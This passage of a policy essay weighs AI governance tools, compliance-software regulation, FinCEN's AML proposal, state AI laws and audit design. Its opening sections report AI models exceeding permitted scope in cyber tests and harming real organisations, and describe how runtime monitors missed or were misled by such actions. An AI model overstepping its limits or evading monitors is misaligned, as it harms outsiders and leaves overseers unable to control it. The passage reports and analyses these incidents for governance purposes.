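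A separate incident supports treating the models' conduct as a cause in its own right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned internet access on, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain what happened.

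All of these accounts come from the company whose models misbehaved. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's environment but has apparently not published its findings yet.

The table compares the checks that a company might have had in place.

| Check | Open internet connection | Reckless conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Unlikely to catch it (judgement) | Would not catch it (judgement) |
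| Questionnaire | Unlikely to catch it (judgement) | Would not catch it (judgement) |
| Configuration check | Very likely to catch it (judgement) | Would not catch it, but would prevent this harm (judgement) |
| Model test | Might catch it, if testers told a model to look for a way out (judgement) | Earlier tests missed it, and a later replica exposed it (Anthropic's tests) |
| Runtime control | Likely to catch it, if it blocked outside connections (judgement) | Mixed results (Anthropic's tests) |

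An inventory would have listed the models, the tests and Irregular's role. It might have shortened the later investigation, since Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access. But an ordinary inventory entry would not have shown that the connection was open. A questionnaire would have been little better, because both companies would sincerely have answered that the environment was sealed. It would have been more useful to ask when somebody last tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, and what happened.

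That attempt is the configuration check. Before a run, a short program tries to load a public web page from the test environment and cancels the run if the page loads. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The program has to run on every machine the model can reach, because a model that can't get online from its own machine may find another that can. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says it now wants its partners to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements that may turn out to be false.

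Testing was the obvious way to find the reckless conduct, and Anthropic had tested the models, but never with an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. It built one after the incidents. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the exercise used software to provoke the models, and whenever one did serious harm, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

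A test also has to influence the decision to release a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, with and without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. The company released that version because the test results weren't clear enough to outweigh its usability, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

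Runtime controls gave the most varied results when Anthropic ran them on records of the first three incidents. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three, largely because they react to any instruction to attack a computer. They would therefore have blocked the test too. A control meant for coding agents would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model, whose attack looked like a normal exercise. A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it had concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

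Anthropic's newest controls, which block attempts to leave a test environment, catch these incidents reliably. But the company built them after the incidents, so a fairer test would use attacks the designers have never seen. Reviewers also have to take the alerts seriously, and in related work, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training exercises as false positives.

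All ten commercial platforms that Yang and colleagues examined offer an inventory, which is one of the checks that would have helped least here. An inventory would help most in other cases, such as when a lender has forgotten that an old credit model is still rejecting applicants. Before comparing features, a buyer should therefore choose a few failures that would do serious harm and work through them in the same way.

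### Whether companies with a platform have fewer incidents

The studies of compliance checkers, benchmarks and PASTA don't count incidents at companies that use governance tools, and neither does Gartner's survey. Buyers therefore can't use any of them to work out how much harm a platform prevents.

Incidents are hard to count because they can go unnoticed. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, which prompted a search of about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If Anthropic hadn't searched, it would have recorded no incidents. A study based on companies' own reports would therefore have the same flaw as a count of recorded violations, because both miss whatever nobody looked for.

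A fairer study would have the same outside team search the records of companies with and without a platform. A vendor could make this possible by choosing at random which new customers get the platform now and which get it six months later. The team would compare the two groups over those six months, using the companies' logs as well as complaints from their customers and from outsiders.

The team would have to concentrate on activity that could do serious damage, such as agents with internet access or models that decide who gets a loan, rather than read a random sample of the logs. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, so a random million would probably have included none of the seven.

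## Deciding what a regulator can rely on

Regulators must decide how much to rely on compliance software before anyone has run such a study. A lender that buys an approved tool may ask in return for fewer inspections, or for a legal defence if an applicant sues. O'Keefe and Frazier make the most careful case for granting requests like these. They expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap, so lawmakers could pass a rule now that takes effect when the software is ready. Regulators could later treat a firm's proper use of that software as evidence that the firm complied.

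One of the paper's two authors generally favours AI regulation and the other is wary of it. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version published in Lawfare, presents their idea as a trade in which supporters of rules agree to wait and opponents commit to rules later. The public gains from this trade only if cheap compliance also changes what companies do.

### What gets cheaper

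Ohm (2025), a law professor, goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* and expects the cost of compliance to fall so close to zero that lawmakers can stop worrying about it. As support, he goes through the EU AI Act and argues that AI can already do at least part of every task it requires, from documenting a model and analysing its training data to making training videos for staff.

The forecast covers roughly what O'Keefe and Frazier call administrative costs, including the human judgement that goes into the paperwork. If a government bans facial recognition, the police have to remove their systems and find other ways to investigate, but Ohm's "compliance burden" doesn't include those expenses.

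Suppose a lender spends $200,000 a year documenting its credit model and would have to spend $1 million to repair a fault in it. Software that made documentation free would save the $200,000, but the repair would still cost $1 million. If the penalty for the fault is $5 million, a lender that cares only about money will make the repair only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Software that writes documents doesn't raise that chance, and may lower it if a tidy file reassures the inspector. Software that gives the inspector a searchable record of every refused application might raise it from 10% to 30%, which would make the repair worth the money. Whether a tool makes faults easier for an outsider to find therefore matters much more than what the paperwork costs.

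Ohm doesn't claim that a rule is good just because it is cheap to comply with. He worries that lawmakers will write laws so complex that only software can follow them, which would create new opportunities for fraud. He also accepts that software can't take over duties that consist of people dealing with each other, such as a board review or a public consultation. O'Keefe and Frazier expect higher compliance costs to remain after automation than Ohm does. For example, better software can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model.

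Some people doubt that AI can do this work, and Ohm replies that if AI is too error-prone for routine compliance, it surely needs regulating. That is a fair point about whether to regulate AI, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to believe a report that an AI wrote, because the report may well be wrong if the doubters are right.

### Rules that wait for the software

An automatability trigger is a clause that brings a regulation into force only once software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate it with an imaginary law against exporting certain AI models without permission. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model does this currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company may not be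 able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that a suitable automated test exists. The test would have to identify covered models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. All these numbers are placeholders.

This trigger caps the cost of finding out whether the law applies, but not the cost of obeying it. A company that has spent $10 million on a model and then can't export it loses far more than $10,000.

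The error rates would be harder to achieve than the price. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300 models known to be dangerous to show that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, and the test would have to catch every one. That many probably don't exist, and confirming that each one was dangerous would take the same expensive expert work that the test is meant to replace. The evaluator could reach 300 with slightly altered copies of one dangerous model, but that would mostly repeat a single test. If the Secretary reads the condition strictly, the law may never take effect. Allowing a miss rate of up to 10% would require only about 30 dangerous models, but the test would let more dangerous models through.

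If dangerous models are rare, even a test this accurate could raise mostly false alarms, as banks' software does. O'Keefe and Frazier allow for this by requiring the test to produce a summary that a person can review.

They also admit that AI may become dangerous before it can automate compliance. They reply that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the risk grows with a model's general ability. That is plausible for pathogens but not for lending, where a simple statistical model that can do nothing else can still wrongly deny loans to thousands of people.

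The Lawfare version adds that the sample wording does not require the Secretary to decide, so an administration that dislikes the law could delay it indefinitely. Lawmakers could set a final date on which the law takes effect even if the Secretary has not decided. That date is hard to choose because nobody knows how fast the tools will improve, but an error of a year or two does less harm when the date is only a backstop.

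Someone trying to build a model that can engineer pathogens could also use the test's score as a training target. The obvious protection is for a government laboratory to keep the test and run it for companies, but that conflicts with making it generally available and would probably raise the price.

Courts can create something like a trigger without a statute. Ohm describes a German copyright case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled links to billions of online images. The law lets copyright owners opt out of some data mining if they say so in "machine readable" form. The trial court in Hamburg thought that ordinary terms of service could qualify, because language models can now read them. (LAION still won, under an exception for scientific research.) On that view, a company's duty to respect opt-outs grew without announcement when software became able to find them, whereas a written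 trigger would at least give companies notice.

### Treating a tool as evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several possible rewards for a firm that properly uses an approved tool. Regulators might inspect the firm less often, or presume in an enforcement case that it complied unless they can show otherwise. A statute might also make use of the tool conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. This last reward is by far the riskiest, because a loan applicant could prove that the tool was wrong about a lender and still lose the case.

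Rewarding lenders for using a compliance tool can also make its use worthless as evidence that a lender is careful. If 80% of lenders are careful, and 60% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones buy the tool, then about 92% of its users are careful. An inspector could reasonably start with the lenders that don't use it. Once the law rewards users, every lender has a reason to buy the tool. If they all do, 80% of users are careful, the same as for lenders in general, and the inspector can no longer learn anything from whether a lender owns it.

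Passing a compliance tool's checks is better evidence that a firm is careful than buying the tool, as long as careless firms can't learn to pass. For example, if 80% of lenders are careful, and the tool passes 95% of careful lenders and 20% of careless ones, a pass raises the chance that a lender is careful from 80% to 95%. If careless lenders learn to pass 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 83%.

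O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to any firm that manipulates the tool or gives it incomplete or misleading information. They also want regulators to be confident that the tool delivers safety in real use, not only in tests. These are the right conditions, but enforcing them takes work. TD Bank's software ran as instructed on the 8% of transactions it examined, so an official who looked only at its results would have had no reason to object. To know whether a firm's information is complete, the regulator has to check how much of the firm's activity the tool examines, which is a good part of the inspection the tool was supposed to replace. The regulator still saves some effort, because it can test the tool once and use the result at many firms.

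Somebody also has to approve the tool. If vendors choose and pay the certifier, the certifier has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who depends on a compliance platform for clients. A public agency doesn't have that problem, but it may lack skilled staff, and its officials will be embarrassed to admit that a tool they approved doesn't work. Approval would also have to lapse whenever the vendor changes the underlying AI model. Monthly updates would mean twelve approvals a year, so the agency would need a standard set of tests it can run in a day or two.

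When companies all use the same compliance tool, they also share its faults. Suppose 50 lenders each use a tool with a 2% chance per year of a hidden fault that lets a biased credit model through. If the faults are independent, one lender a year is affected on average, and the chance that six or more are affected in the same year is less than one in a thousand. If all 50 share one tool, the average is the same, but about once every 50 years all 50 are affected together.

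O'Keefe and Frazier want several approved vendors, mainly to keep prices down. Having several would also limit shared faults, unless the vendors all build on the same language model. But when lenders share a tool, a regulator that finds a fault in it can have it corrected at all 50 lenders in a week. Sharing a tool is therefore more tolerable where the harm can be undone. Lenders can reopen applications they wrongly refused, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

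### FinCEN's proposal

FinCEN wants to judge US banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by whether they work. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the rule FinCEN proposed in April, would require a bank to establish a programme with risk assessments, controls, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer in the United States. The bank would then have to maintain the programme, which means carrying it out in all material respects.

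The proposal would make it harder to penalise a bank that has properly established its programme. FinCEN, and the banking agencies acting on its behalf, could take enforcement or other significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. The agencies would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice, except in urgent cases, and consider its views. Criminal liability would not change.

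FinCEN says this does not permit "paper programs". If a bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, the bank has not properly established a programme, and the higher bar doesn't protect it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, FinCEN's list of failures that could still lead to action includes monitoring that misses "material volumes or types of transactions". The 92% that TD Bank's monitoring missed would surely qualify.

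Smaller gaps are harder to classify. When TD began offering Zelle in 2017 without monitoring it, few customers were probably using it yet, so an examiner might have struggled to call the gap systemic. The examiner could have commented informally, but TD's managers had ignored their own staff on similar points for years. Or the examiner could have argued that a new payment service changed the bank's risks, so TD's programme was no longer properly established. Much would depend on how the examiner classified the gap, and FinCEN has asked for comments on whether the distinction is clear enough.

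The proposal also gives banks some credit for using technology. When FinCEN's director decides whether to act against a bank, one factor would be whether the bank uses AI or other advanced tools that produce "demonstrable outputs" as evidence that its programme is effective. A bank could cite a doubling of its suspicious activity reports, but that alone wouldn't show that the programme was effective. FinCEN has asked how the director should weigh such activities, and a good answer would be to count only results that someone outside the bank has checked. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* advises banks that these factors may influence regulators but are not safe harbours, and that the proposal doesn't require any particular technology.

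Some of the other changes could weaken the checks on the software. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that auditors must be independent, but also that they should not substitute their own judgement for the bank's. That protects banks from arbitrary criticism, but it could also discourage an auditor from challenging a decision like TD's to leave out most cheques, which the bank could have described as a judgement about risk. FinCEN also shares banks' concerns about applying model risk management (validating models before and during use) to anti-money-laundering work. Lighter validation would save money, but validation is one of the few routine checks that might reveal a missing data feed.

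The director would also consider whether a bank gives investigators highly useful information. But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal doesn't cover greater openness about how investigators use banks' reports. Banks would therefore earn credit for providing useful information, but mostly couldn't tell whether their information was useful.

None of this is in force. Morrison Foerster reports that the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal only in July. FinCEN plans to allow 12 months between issuing the final rule and putting it into effect, so banks are unlikely to operate under it before the end of 2027.

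### Texas, Colorado and FedRAMP 20x

Texas and Colorado have gone further than FinCEN and written legal defences into their AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through an internal review if the company also "substantially complies" with a recognised framework such as NIST's. This rewards companies for looking for violations and finding them, which is better than rewarding them for having policies. The requirement for substantial compliance is weak, however, because NIST's framework sets no maximum error rate for a credit model.

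Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, included a similar defence for companies that find and correct a violation. It also presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out the law's duties, which are largely risk policies, impact assessments and notices. A lender with complete paperwork could have benefited from that presumption in court even if nobody had tested its model properly, although the state could have rebutted it. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, so a company should check the current text before relying on either protection.

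The US government comes closest to accepting automated evidence directly in FedRAMP, its scheme for approving cloud services. Suppliers traditionally wrote long descriptions of their security controls. Under FedRAMP 20x, which began with pilots in 2025, they supply machine-readable evidence on a set of security indicators, much of it from repeated automated checks. Assessors can then focus on whether those checks measure the right things.

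This suits cloud security because a program can check many of the requirements directly, such as whether an administrator's login needs a second factor. It suits lending less well, because no server setting shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of breaches at suppliers approved by the old and new methods. As the buyer, the government could make that comparison by recording breaches in the same way for both groups.

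### New York City's hiring audits

New York City is a warning about relying on audits that the regulator seldom checks. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish results showing large disparities and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws.

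Employers also decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply will publish nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that uses no software.

In December 2025 the state comptroller's office reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few would have complained even with a perfect helpline.

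The comptroller's 17 cases were only potential violations, and they concern whether employers did what the law requires, not whether the software discriminated. Still, the second review took little effort and produced a very different result.

### When the regulator does its own testing

The EU has given its regulator more direct powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, appoint outside experts and fine the company. O'Keefe and Frazier note that companies can still rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The EU therefore gives companies a legal benefit for following a framework while keeping the power to check their models.

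Such tests don't depend on what the company chose to report. But they need scarce staff and a lot of computing power, and the Commission can't test every model after every update. Its testing authority also covers only general-purpose models, so the tests won't show how a lender uses one.

There is some evidence that firms change what they do when supervisors use technology to oversee them. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, studies software that Brazil's central bank uses to oversee banks. After what the paper calls a "SupTech event" (short for supervisory technology), banks revealed inconsistencies in how they had reported risk. They also cut lending to less creditworthy firms. The first result is particularly useful to a regulator, because a bank has no reason to use its own compliance software to expose figures it would rather leave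 alone.

In a summary of the work, Degryse and colleagues attribute the effect to moral suasion: banks respond to the supervisor's pressure without waiting for a formal penalty. If they are right, a supervisor who found the same inconsistencies by hand might get the same response, and the software helps mainly by finding more of them.

Lower risk-taking is still an intermediate measure. It should make bank failures less likely, but some of the firms that lost credit may have been sound. The researchers found small indirect effects on less creditworthy borrowers, which a regulator should count as a harm. The result also may not apply to AI, because a central bank regularly receives loan data from the banks it supervises, while most authorities that deal with AI receive nothing comparable from the companies that use it.

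*The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Peia's slides discussing the Brazilian study, cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 64 financial supervisors already had at least one such tool. Probably few of them have measured the effect as carefully as the Brazilian researchers did.

### A procedure for a regulator

A hypothetical state regulator oversees 200 lenders that all use the same AI governance platform. The lenders ask for fewer inspections because the platform monitors their credit models. The table shows what it might cost to find out whether the lenders should get fewer inspections. The quantities are invented, and staff time costs $100 an hour.

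| Step | Work involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm and how to measure it | 300 hours of the regulator's time | $30,000 |
| Demand coverage figures | 80 hours at each lender | $1,600,000 |
| Run seeded tests | 200 planted cases at each of 20 lenders, at half an hour each | $200,000 |
| Assign the auditors | Repeating 10 of the 200 audits, at $15,000 each | $150,000 |
| Return feedback on reports | One hour on each of 500 reports | $50,000 |
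| Test outcomes before granting protection | Half an hour on each of 4,000 refused applications | $200,000 |

The total is about $2.2 million, or $11,000 per lender. Most of it goes to coverage in the first year, when each lender has to connect its loan records to the platform's logs.

The regulator starts by writing down the harm, here creditworthy people being refused loans. It measures this by having an independent underwriter review a random sample of refusals. Lenders will object that naming one harm draws attention away from others, as the limit on truckers' hours seems to have drawn attention away from speeding. The regulator should therefore also track a second harm, without announcing in advance which one.

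Each lender then reports what share of its lending decisions the platform examined, separately for each product and model. Small lenders will object to the expense, and the experience of small brokers suggests that the objection is reasonable, so small lenders could start by comparing total counts instead of individual records. Banks should send their coverage figures to the regulator in confidence, because criminals would learn from published figures which payments nobody monitors.

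For the seeded tests, the regulator plants wrongly refused applications among real ones and counts how many the platform flags. It tests 20 lenders chosen at random, because a platform that works at one may have the wrong settings at another. The vendor can fairly object that artificial cases differ from real ones, but it will find a bad score hard to dismiss. The regulator has to write new, secret cases every year, and it may need legal authority to put false applications into a lender's systems.

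Lenders still pay for their audits, but through a common fund. The regulator assigns the auditors by lottery and has a second firm repeat one audit in 20. In the Gujarat trial, a similar package made auditors report far more truthfully. The main objection is that an official who controls the list of auditors can favour friends or admit firms that know nothing about credit models. The lottery deals with favouritism among listed firms, but deciding which firms to list still takes judgement, so the regulator should publish its reasons for every refusal. In many places this step would also need new legislation.

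Lenders also need to hear which of their incident reports were useful. Reading 500 reports and recording whether each led to any action takes one person about three months. In criminal cases, investigators will object that feedback could reveal an investigation, so it should come late and cover only groups of similar reports. Feedback can also make firms send more of what the regulator already likes and miss new kinds of harm. The regulator should therefore keep reading a random sample of the reports that nobody has marked as important.

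The regulator should consider legal protection only then, starting with a benefit it can easily withdraw. It could choose half of the 200 lenders at random, inspect them less often for two years, and have underwriters re-examine 20 refused applications from every lender. If about 10% of refusals are normally wrong, this sample would probably be large enough to detect a rise of four percentage points or more at the less-inspected lenders. If there is no such rise, the regulator can extend the lighter inspections to everyone, with an end date and a new test whenever the platform changes substantially. If several such tests go well, the regulator could grant a presumption of compliance, which should always be rebuttable.

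Vendors will answer that firms have less reason to buy good tools if protection comes years later, and that some people will suffer harm in the meantime that a tool would have prevented. This is a real drawback and the best argument for running the trial quickly. Vendors will also point out that no trial could ever show a result for very rare disasters. In those cases the regulator should give no protection for using a tool and spend its money on testing the AI systems itself. A company could still show the tool's results to a court, but it would have to persuade the judge that they were right.
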